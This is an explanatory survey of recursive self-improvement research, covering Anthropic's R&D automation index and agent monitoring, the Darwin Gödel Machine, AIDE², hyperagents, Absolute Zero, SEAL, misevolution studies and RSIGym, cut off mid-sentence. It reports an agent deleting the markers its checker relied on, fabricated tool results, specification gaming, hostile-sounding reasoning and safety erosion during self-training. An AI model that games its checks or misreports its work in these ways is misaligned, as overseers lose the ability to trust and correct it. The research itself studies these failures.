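AI companies also use language models in their own research. Anthropic publishes figures on how much of this work its Claude models do, but these figures are harder to interpret than a score against a baseline.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a benchmark in which an AI system must reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Anthropic adds that such tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development.

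As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the unchanged parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up one part. The same law limited how much a faster kernel could shorten Gemini's training.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how far it has automated its AI research and development. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" the work at this level. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work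 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the work measured was at AL5.

The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic made the index. The company extracted about 15,000 tasks from a sample of internal messages and documents from July 2026 and grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff and AI systems carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels.

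The evaluator may therefore miss the same flaws in Claude's work that Claude misses, as other automated judges do. Also, because so much of the work was already at AL3, a moderate improvement in Claude could move many tasks to AL4 at once. So a jump from 1% to 26% need not mean that Claude became 26 times as useful.

The index also doesn't measure how fast research is going. If all tasks used to take equal time, and the 26% that Claude leads now took no time while the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or lower, because people have to supervise and check its work.

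Supervision depends heavily on automation. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor examines every action before it takes effect. That month it blocked at least 21,000 of more than one billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see roughly 50 of them.

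These agents ran on computing power that Anthropic supplied. In one week of July, the company devoted to safety work about 6% of its computing for AI research and development, and about 12% of its computing for the AI-driven part of that research. According to IT之家, Anthropic cautioned that safety research often needs less computing than training does, so these shares do not measure the whole effort.

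All these figures come from Anthropic. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to have outside evaluators work inside it, with access to systems and data comparable to its employees'. They could check the index by rating a sample of the same tasks themselves.

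## The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself

DARWIN and ASI-Evolve search for better training code, but the human-written programs that run these searches don't change. A coding agent can also edit its own harness, because the harness is ordinary code. It then needs a way to decide which changes to keep.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's 2003 paper *Gödel Machines* describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

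The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, the known properties of its environment, and a utility function that defines what its user wants. As the overview *2006* (2007) explains, a proof searcher works through pairs of programs and proofs until it proves that running one of the programs would raise the expected utility. The machine then runs that program, which changes the machine itself. The proof must also show that switching now is better than continuing to search, so the machine does not adopt a small improvement if it can prove that waiting for a larger one would be better.

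Nobody can write such axioms for an agent built on a language model. Whether a new tool helps depends on how the model was trained and which tasks it is given, and no theory predicts this from the model's weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a testing tool made for one setup that might confuse an agent working in another. A Gödel machine would also have to reject any helpful change that it could not prove beneficial.

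### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang and colleagues, who revised their paper in March 2026, replaced the proof with a test. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one simple coding agent, a Python program around a language model. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. The model's weights stay fixed, so the DGM can improve only the harness. In each of 80 rounds, it creates a new agent in four steps:

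1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this improvement to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The DGM tests the child on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The tests come in stages because it costs about $350 to test one agent on 60 tasks from SWE-bench, the more expensive of the two benchmarks. Every child first gets 10 tasks. If it passes, it gets 50 more. If it then solves over 40% of the 60 and is one of the two best agents in the archive, it gets another 140.

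A child can enter the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. The rule for choosing parents favours agents that score well and have few working children:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here s is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is its number of working children. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the archive holds an agent that solves half its tasks and two children that score lower:

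| Agent | Share solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 50% | 2 | 0.167 | 34.5% |
| First child | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 55.7% |
| Second child | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 9.8% |

The first child is the most likely choice, although its parent scores higher. Even the second child has a chance, in case its code leads to something better later. In the main run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

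### Results from 2025

SWE-bench asks an agent to fix reported problems in real Python projects. Zhang and colleagues used a version from which people had removed the unsolvable tasks. The DGM's best agent solved 50% of 200 tasks, up from 20% for the first agent. The best open, human-designed agent that the benchmark's maintainers had checked solved 51% of the same tasks in April 2025. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the DGM's score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

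The agents that achieved these scores ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models can do well on such benchmarks with simpler harnesses. The comparisons between agents on the same model are therefore more useful today than the scores themselves.

Most of the successful changes were familiar software engineering. The agent gained a tool that could show part of a file and replace a single passage. It also learned to try again when its solution was empty or changed only the tests, and to have a model choose the best of several attempts.

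The researchers paid about $22,000 for the SWE-bench run, which took about two weeks. They ran the agents in sandboxes (closed environments) with time limits. Within those limits, an agent could rewrite itself to use more computing, for instance by making several attempts at each task. The best agents cost more to run than the first one, so part of the gain may come from extra spending.

To find out which parts of the DGM mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran versions without them:

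| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, test subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, there was almost no progress, because one bad edit made all later ones harder. Self-modification mattered less, since the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points when the first agent made every edit, compared with 30 points for the full DGM. The 11-point difference suggests that improved agents made better edits. Also, 51.3% of the full DGM's children could still edit code, but only 32.5% could with the first agent as the only editor.

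This comparison has weaknesses. All versions had the same number of rounds, but the full DGM cost more than twice as much as the version with a fixed editor, which cost about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full DGM three times on Polyglot, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but report only one score for each reduced version.

They then tested whether the improvements carried over to other models and benchmarks:

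| Evolved on | Tested on | Model in the test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | Same as in the Polyglot run | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Same as in the SWE-bench run | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
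| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench transferred well. The agent that evolved on Polyglot, where agents used o3-mini to solve the tasks, scored just over one point higher than the initial agent when both ran on Claude. Zhang and colleagues count this as transfer too, but such a small gain suggests that many of the changes made up for weaknesses of o3-mini.

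### How an agent gamed its evaluator

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to reduce false reports of tool use. With very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the record of every real tool call. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating one of these records. A checker searched for these imitations, and an agent could score up to 2 points by avoiding them and using real tools.

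One agent scored 1.67 without cheating. Another got the full 2 points after only two changes in its lineage. Its code no longer added the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent tool results, but the checker could no longer detect when it did.

The score showed no sign of a problem. People could see the cheating by reading the edit behind the perfect score, because the DGM keeps the code and ancestry of every agent. Reading edits is practical for a run of 150 rounds, but much harder for a search with many thousands of edits.

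The checker was outside the code that the agent could edit, and the researchers also hid it from the agent. Gaming was more frequent when they did not hide it. Keeping the evaluator separate therefore helps, but this checker relied on markers that the agent's own code produced. If the sandbox had recorded the tool calls, the agent could not have removed the evidence by editing itself. But even a secure record does not help if the score measures the wrong thing. For example, an agent could avoid all false reports by never using tools, which the second point of the score guarded against.

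In the main runs, o1 could see the benchmark's private tests when it proposed improvements, so it might have passed answers to particular tasks on to the agent. Zhang and colleagues read through logs and code changes and found no sign of this. The SWE-bench agent's gain on Polyglot also suggests it had not simply memorised answers.

### Whether good agents have good descendants

The DGM chooses parents partly by their test scores, on the assumption that a better programmer will also be better at reprogramming itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do.

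They borrowed the idea of a clade from the biologist Julian Huxley. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, as mammals are. The clade metaproductivity (CMP) of an agent a is the score that the best member of its clade can be expected to have when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], where a′ ranges over the final clade of a

U is the share of tasks an agent solves, and E is the average over all the ways the search could continue. This value is unknown while the search is running. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it by pooling the test results of everyone in the clade so far:

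estimated CMP = tasks passed by the clade ÷ tasks attempted by the clade

Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tasks and its two children pass 3 of 10 each. A's clade has then passed 18 of 40, or 45%. Agent B passes 8 of 20 and its children pass 6 and 7 of 10, so its clade has passed 21 of 40, or 52.5%. A search based only on each agent's own score would favor A, with 60% against 40%. HGM gives B the better chance of becoming the next parent. It chooses by a random draw, so that clades with few results still get a chance.

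Wang and colleagues compared HGM with the DGM and with SICA, the agent from *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), which edits its own code to improve its cost, speed and test scores. The measures that guide the DGM and SICA correlated only weakly to moderately with metaproductivity, at 0.27 to 0.44. The correlation for HGM's estimate was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot.

HGM's best agent solved 56.67% of the SWE-bench tasks, while the best agents from the other two systems solved 53.33% and 50%. If the test had 60 tasks, like the second stage of the DGM's tests, these scores correspond to 34, 32 and 30 solved tasks, so HGM's lead is small. The difference in computing is clearer, since HGM needed 2.38 times fewer CPU-hours. Wang and colleagues also took an agent that had evolved with GPT-5 mini and ran it with the larger GPT-5 on SWE-bench Lite, another set of tasks, where it matched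 the best human-designed agents whose results had been officially checked.

Some of the saving may come from how HGM schedules its tests rather than from the new estimate. HGM decides after each task whether to test an agent further or create a new one, so it can quickly drop an agent that keeps failing, whereas the DGM commits a whole batch of tasks to each new agent.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew the true CMP could act as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests can be repeated under the same conditions, that finding proofs uses no resources and that every self-modification uses the same amount. HGM has only an estimate of CMP, so the theorem does not guarantee that HGM's choices are optimal.

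A high CMP does not prove that an agent is good at making improvements. Its descendants also inherit its code and may succeed because that code was a good starting point. To measure this skill separately, researchers have to let different improvers work on the same agent.

### AIDE²

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with AIDE², a two-level system from the company Weco AI. A research agent gets a program and a fixed sum of money, and tries to raise the program's score on tasks such as training a model. A second agent rewrites the research agent's code. AIDE² keeps a rewrite if the new version beats the best earlier one on private data. All versions have the same budget for each task, so a version cannot win by spending more, which was possible in the DGM.

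In eight days, the second agent proposed 99 rewrites and AIDE² kept seven. The research agent's average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculated that a noisy evaluator would accept about four of 99 useless changes, so the number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence that they helped. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

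Tests on four other benchmarks are more convincing. The version from step 85, the last one accepted, matched or beat the human-designed agent on all four. One benchmark involved improving a weather-forecasting program, a task unlike any used to select rewrites.

The first version always built on its best solution so far, and its prompts contained the full history of earlier attempts. The version from step 85 switches between five strategies, and its prompts contain a short summary instead. On the four benchmarks, this made a typical prompt 7 to about 50 times shorter, which left more of a fixed budget for new attempts.

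Specification gaming also became less common. In one test, the agents had to speed up small GPU programs, and the researchers checked whether the gains remained when these programs were used in a real training run. The first version gamed the test in 21 of 38 cases (55%) and the version from step 85 in 12 (32%), only three fewer than the human-designed agent's 15 (39%). One rewrite had added a reminder that a hidden test would score each solution, but Srikanth and colleagues could not determine which changes caused the decline.

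Another rewrite included a patch that affected the evaluator. The scoring script for one task had crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the patch prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that AIDE² repaired the flaw instead of exploiting it. Still, the patch shows that the agent's code could influence its private score, and part of the rise in that score may come from the repair.

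In the main run, the human-designed agent made every rewrite, so the improver never changed. Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an evolved agent, the version from step 47, could do this job better. Each improver made three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same research agent. Their average final scores were almost equal (0.780 and 0.782). The evolved agent reached its final level after about 20 steps and the human-designed one after about 40, but three runs are too few to establish a difference, and more would have been too expensive. The test also did not compare the evolved agent with its own ancestor, so it could not show whether the rewrites had made it a better improver.

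### Letting the system edit its improvement procedure

In the DGM, o1 proposes improvements by following instructions that people wrote and no agent can change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. A hyperagent is one program with two parts: a task agent that solves problems and a meta agent that can rewrite both the task agent and itself.

Zhang and colleagues first let hyperagents evolve on two kinds of task. One was predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and the other was writing reward functions for training a simulated robot. They then moved the evolved hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. The meta agent could no longer change itself, and it had 50 attempts to produce a better task agent. By transferring only one part of the hyperagent in some runs, the researchers could separate the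 effects of the two:

| Evolved part transferred | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

The third row is the strongest evidence here that a system has become better at improving. With the same initial task agent and number of attempts, the evolved meta agent produced a large gain and the original produced none. Agents from the DGM, which the researchers had adapted by hand to the first two tasks, also gained nothing on the new one. The evolved meta agents had added a record of past scores and a memory of what had worked, which are useful for any task.

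However, the first task agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. A human-designed grader scored 0.67, slightly more than the evolved system. The original meta agent was also deliberately simple, which made it easier to improve on than a good one would have been.

The advantage was much smaller in longer runs, where hyperagents could keep modifying both parts for 200 rounds. Those with earlier experience reached a median score of 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement. In these experiments, the hyperagents could not change the language models, the tests or the rule for choosing parents.

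## Absolute Zero and SEAL, models that make their own training material

The Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents improve the code around a language model and leave its weights unchanged. A model can also help to change its own weights by producing material for its next round of training. One reason to try this is an expected shortage of human text. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) cites a projection that by 2028 developers will have trained the largest models on all publicly available human text. A model can generate more training data from a fixed amount of human text, as Yang showed in his dissertation. Absolute Zero starts its training with even less human text.

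### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one language model both invent programming problems and solve them. They gave it a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and say it could have started without one.

Each problem involves a program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to work out the part it cannot see. Take a program that doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, so that [1, 2, 3] gives 12. It can serve for three kinds of problem:

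- **Deduction:** the solver sees the program and [1, 2, 3], and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** the solver sees the program and 12, and finds an input that produces it. The answer [6] is also correct, because the checker runs the program on whatever input the solver gives.
- **Induction:** the solver sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. The checker tests it on further inputs that the solver has not seen.

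A Python interpreter computes the outputs, so the model never writes the answers it is graded against. The system rejects programs that crash, use forbidden modules, or give different outputs when run twice.

The model earns rewards in both roles. As solver, it gets 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one in the right format, and −1 for a badly formatted one. As proposer of a valid problem, it gets a reward that depends on s, the share of its own attempts at the problem that succeed:

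reward = 0 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise

The model makes eight attempts to estimate s:

| Successes in eight attempts | s | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

A problem that the model always or never solves teaches it little, so the problem gets no reward. The reward is highest when one attempt in eight succeeds, but if a problem's true success rate is one in eight, all eight attempts will fail 34% of the time and the reward will be zero. For a true success rate p and independent attempts, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 0.26. The rule therefore favours problems that the model can solve about one time in four, and these become harder as the model improves.

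Reinforcement learning then updates the weights, which both roles share. Each batch contained 384 examples, 64 for each combination of role and problem type, and training ran for 500 steps on GPUs that the researchers supplied. The paper's phrase "zero data" applies only to this stage. The models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code, and people wrote the prompts and the checks.

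### Results against human-written problems

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three programming benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The overall score is the average of the programming average and the mathematics average.

| Training | Starting model | Human-written problems | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
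| AceCoder-Rule | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| CodeR1-12k | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their best model beat the best rival, Open-Reasoner-Zero, by 1.8 points overall, but the two had different starting models. When both started from Qwen2.5-7B, Open-Reasoner-Zero led by 1.8 points, so the record was partly due to the choice of starting model. In mathematics alone, a model trained on 484,000 human-written problems scored 45.8, well above either version of Absolute Zero.

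More surprisingly, practice with code carried over well to mathematics. Absolute Zero raised the average mathematics score by 10.9 points for the general model and 15.2 for the coding model, while training on human-written programming problems raised it by an average of only 0.65 points.

Learning to propose better problems contributed little. When the researchers trained only the solver and let an untrained proposer write the problems, the general model scored 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method and 39.8 before training. Removing earlier problems from the proposer's prompt lowered the score more, to 43.8, possibly because the new problems became less varied.

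Larger models gained more. The coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from another family, gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from an existing method that uses human-written problems.

The Llama model also produced some worrying reasoning. At step 132, while planning a "ludicrous" Python function, it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and report several such passages. The prompt had asked for a puzzle hard enough for an intelligence test, and the proposer got a higher reward when the solver failed more often, so the model may have been exaggerating its assignment. The passage is weak evidence of a hostile aim, but the reward did nothing to discourage such reasoning. Zhao and colleagues conclude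 that the method still needs human oversight, even though it does not need human-written problems.

### SEAL

In Absolute Zero, people fix how the weights change after each batch. SEAL, which Zweiger and colleagues developed at MIT, gives the model some control over this. When the model receives new information, it writes a "self-edit", which contains training examples and sometimes settings such as the step size. To teach the model to write useful self-edits about a text, the researchers use this loop:

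1. The model reads a passage and writes five different self-edits.
2. A program trains a separate copy of the model on each one.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program picks the self-edit whose copy did best and trains the model to write more like it.

The reward thus measures how well a model performs after learning from the material. Zweiger and colleagues first tried GRPO and PPO, but training was unstable, so they used this simpler method of imitating successful self-edits.

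Their first experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and passages from SQuAD, a set of encyclopedia passages with human-written questions. The self-edits were lists of implications. From a sentence saying that a bridge replaced a ferry in 1932, for instance, a model might write that people crossed by ferry before 1932. The researchers tested learning from one passage at a time and from 200 passages together:

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
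|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and implications by SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped, so restating its contents is useful. SEAL's implications worked slightly better than those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But with 200 passages, learning to write self-edits raised the score only 2.8 percentage points above that of the untrained model's implications, a difference of about 27 of the 974 questions.

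The second experiment used puzzles from ARC, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. For each self-edit, the model chose from a menu of tools that created extra examples, such as rotated or mirrored grids, or set the step size or the number of passes through the data. After training on 11 puzzles, Llama-3.2-1B wrote five self-edits for each of eight new ones. Of these 40 self-edits, 29 (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before training. The researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the best human-designed settings, which therefore scored 100%. The experiment shows that a model can learn to choose training settings, but eight easy puzzles cannot show how well this works on ARC as a whole.

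SEAL comes close to recursive improvement, because the changes it keeps are meant to make later updates more effective. But the SQuAD comparison doesn't test this cleanly. The same model writes the self-edits and learns from them, so the gain could come from better material or from a model that learns more easily. Zweiger and colleagues suggest using separate teacher and student models, which would also make it possible to swap one while keeping the other fixed.

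The model also has limited control over its updates. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that changes the harness. In SEAL, a self-edit can only supply data and settings to a fixed training procedure chosen by people.

SEAL is also slow. Each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate because SEAL has to train and test a whole model. The SQuAD experiment used two rounds of 50 passages with five self-edits per passage, so its 500 evaluations would take about four to six hours if run one after another.

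Forgetting is a more serious problem. When Zweiger and colleagues had a model learn a series of passages, with a new self-edit for each, its accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually but did not collapse. Training did not reward the model for retaining what it already knew. They suggest adding a penalty for getting worse at earlier tasks.

### When the model is also the judge

The rewards in Absolute Zero and SEAL come from outside the model. Absolute Zero uses a Python interpreter and SEAL uses human-written questions, but most text can't be run as code and has no questions written for it. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own questions while it can still see the passage. SEAL could then learn from any text, but if the model misread a passage when writing a question, it would be rewarded for repeating the mistake in its answer.

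Self-rewarding training goes further by having the model score its own answers, then training it to make the high-scoring ones more likely. The method relies on the observation that judging an answer is often easier than producing one, and its developers hope that the model's judgement and answers will improve together. Zweiger and colleagues object that the model's current ability to judge limits what it can gain. Zhao and colleagues consider learned judges too unreliable for reasoning tasks. Ren and colleagues regard reliable internal evaluation as a problem that has persisted since EURISKO.

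A fairly good judge can first help and then do harm, as a small calculation shows. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, 10% are wrong but persuasive, and 50% are obviously wrong. The judge passes 80% of the right answers, all the persuasive errors and 20% of the obvious ones. After each round of training, the model produces each kind of answer in proportion to its share of the answers that passed.

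| Rounds of training | Right answers | Persuasive errors | Answers the judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10% | 52% |
| 2 | 68% | 27% | 82% |
| 5 | 57% | 43% | 89% |
| 10 | 30% | 70% | 94% |
| 20 | 4% | 96% | 99% |

At first the judge mostly removes obvious errors, so accuracy rises. Once these are gone, training mainly replaces right answers with persuasive errors, because the judge passes those slightly more often than right answers. The judge's scores rise throughout, so they can't be used to decide when to stop. A test with known answers would show accuracy starting to fall after about two rounds.

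Real training may not follow these numbers, particularly if the judge changes too. But the self-judging model that Chen, Zhu and Zheng discuss also received more approval without becoming more accurate.

In the calculation, the answers also become less diverse. By round 20, nearly all of them are of one kind, and even a perfect judge would rarely have a correct answer to reward. An accurate evaluator does not fully prevent this narrowing, which may be why GRPO often made Ba and colleagues' models perform worse when they had many attempts at a problem.

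Zhao and colleagues ran into related difficulties with Absolute Zero. They tried requiring new programs to build on earlier ones, so that problems would become harder, but the model often just returned the earlier program's result unchanged. When they chose recent problems as examples for the proposer, they saw signs of collapse, so they drew examples evenly from all earlier problems. Extra rewards for varied programs made no significant difference.

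### Where the gains stop

Self-training can stall even when the evaluator is correct. After two rounds on SQuAD, SEAL's training material was more effective than GPT-4.1's, but further rounds added less and less. Zweiger and colleagues think the model had settled on one style of material, breaking a passage into simple facts. In Absolute Zero, the 3-billion-weight model's performance on tasks like its training tasks levelled off after about 200 steps, while the larger models kept improving.

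On very hard problems, self-training may never get started. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, trained two Llama models on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. Training with GRPO reduced the 3-billion-weight model's accuracy from 4.0% to 2.1% and the 8-billion-weight model's from 6.6% to 5.6%, though the second drop is small enough to be chance. If a model has a 4% chance of success on each attempt, 72% of groups of eight attempts will contain no correct answer to learn from.

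Drawing more samples from a model helps only slowly, because the model rarely produces answers to which it assigns low probability. Xu and colleagues therefore added operations from evolutionary search, including crossover, which combines parts of two answers. The model also breaks each problem into smaller goals, so partly correct answers can earn credit. Xu and colleagues report that this brought consistent gains where the standard methods failed. They also argue on theoretical grounds that combined answers can fall outside the range a model normally produces. This makes the answers more varied but not necessarily correct, so the method still needs a reliable way to check them. In training, they were checked against known answers.

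### Safety behaviour during self-training

A model can also lose safe behaviour that its reward does not measure. Absolute Zero rewards a model for proposing and solving programming problems, so becoming more willing to help with a crime would not lower its score. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls such harmful side effects of self-improvement "misevolution" and looks for them in systems that change their weights, memory, tools or workflow.

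To study the effects of changing the weights, Shao and colleagues tested published Absolute Zero models with 7 and 14 billion weights on several sets of harmful requests. They also tested AgentGen, a 70-billion-weight Llama model that had trained on tasks and environments it generated itself. All the models behaved less safely after self-training. The researchers then repeated Absolute Zero's training on two 7-billion-weight models for 200 steps and measured safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, so the damage did not come from a single bad update.

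SEAgent, a model that operates a computer and creates harder tasks for itself based on its recent failures, also became less safe in most of the risk categories tested. After self-training, it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing websites.

These comparisons do not show that self-made training material is worse than other material. Narrow training on human-written problems might also weaken refusals, and a fair test would use the same starting model and number of steps for both kinds of training. The Absolute Zero models also started from base models, which developers had not yet trained to act as safe assistants. AgentGen is more relevant here because it started from a model that already had this training.

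Keeping the weights fixed did not prevent the problem. SE-Agent is a coding agent that summarises useful strategies from its past attempts and puts them in later prompts. Shao and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights, for three rounds of ordinary software repairs. They then asked it to write harmful code:

| Measure | Without memory | With memory from three rounds |
|---|---|---|
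| Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Requests that succeeded in producing harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% |

Refusals fell by 45 points even though the strategies came from repairing software, not from harmful requests. Part of the drop may be due to the extra coding advice in the prompt rather than to anything specific the agent had learned. A comparison with human-written advice of the same length could separate these effects. Someone using the agent would see the same drop in refusals whatever the cause.

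An agent with memory can also learn to pursue approval at its users' expense. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of earlier actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose what had worked before over what the user or the business needed. In one case, a medical agent told a person who had been shot to take deep breaths, because reassurance had earned good feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible of the seven models and GPT-5 the least. The researchers designed the histories to contain misleading patterns, so the 60% figure is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

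Agents that made their own tools created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases. When they looked for tools online, they failed to reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time.

Shao and colleagues describe their proposed remedies as preliminary. Developers usually protect a model's safe behaviour by adding suitable examples to its training data, but this is harder when the model creates the data during training. The penalty that Zweiger and colleagues suggest for forgetting could be extended to cover a decline in refusals. Developers could also undo harmful updates. Ren and colleagues describe an algorithm from the 1990s that reversed a learner's changes to itself unless they led to faster long-term gains in reward. Similarly, a developer could test each new version of a model for safety and return to the previous one if refusals had declined. Shao and colleagues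 took measurements every ten steps, which shows that such testing is feasible during training, although it would catch only the kinds of decline that the tests cover.

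## RSIGym, where an agent spends a research budget

In Absolute Zero and SEAL, researchers decided in advance how the models would use the GPUs. In RSIGym (October 2026), an agent that tries to improve another system makes many of these decisions itself and runs its experiments on a fixed budget.

### How the account works

The agent works in a small container, a closed environment with ordinary processors and no GPU. The container holds its notes, its data and the code of the harness it is improving. Heavier computing happens elsewhere, and the agent buys it from five services that Meng and colleagues provide:

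| Service | What the agent sends | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Data and settings | A new version of the model |
| Inference | A prompt | An answer from the model it is improving |
| Data generation | A prompt | An answer from a stronger model, for use as training material |
| Evaluation | A model and a harness | Scores and full logs |
| Sandboxes | Code to run | The results |

Meng and colleagues give each run its own key, with a list of permissions and a balance. When the agent calls a service, a central authorisation program checks that the permissions cover the request and that money remains. If both checks pass, the service does the work, and the program then records the cost. When the balance runs out, the agent can make no more paid calls, and any training in progress stops. The agent can check its balance at any time, so it can decide, for instance, whether to test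 one candidate thoroughly or several roughly.

Paying by the job avoids giving each agent its own GPU, which would sit idle while the agent was thinking. The account does not cover the model that runs the agent or the final test of the improved system, which Meng and colleagues pay for separately.

The researchers can also use permissions to limit what the agent can improve. If they withdraw access to training and data generation, the agent can improve only the harness. If they allow training but fix the harness and the training settings, it can improve only the data. In the main study, the agents could change the harness, the data and the training settings.

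### The RSI-Index

Six agents took part in the main study. All started with the base model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base and a very simple harness. Each agent made five runs, one for each benchmark, with $500 per run.

SWE-bench Verified consists of software repairs, Terminal-Bench 2.0 of work at a command line, AIME of competition mathematics, GPQA Diamond of graduate-level science questions, and SkillsBench of tasks from science, offices and finance. The improved system attempts every task three times, and its score s is the average reward, from 0 to 1. If s₀ is the score before the run, then:

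share of the gap closed = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

The RSI-Index is the mean of this share over the five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 5 raised the score from 0.1767 to 0.5033. It gained 0.3266 out of a possible 0.8233, so it closed about 40% of the gap. Its other runs work the same way:

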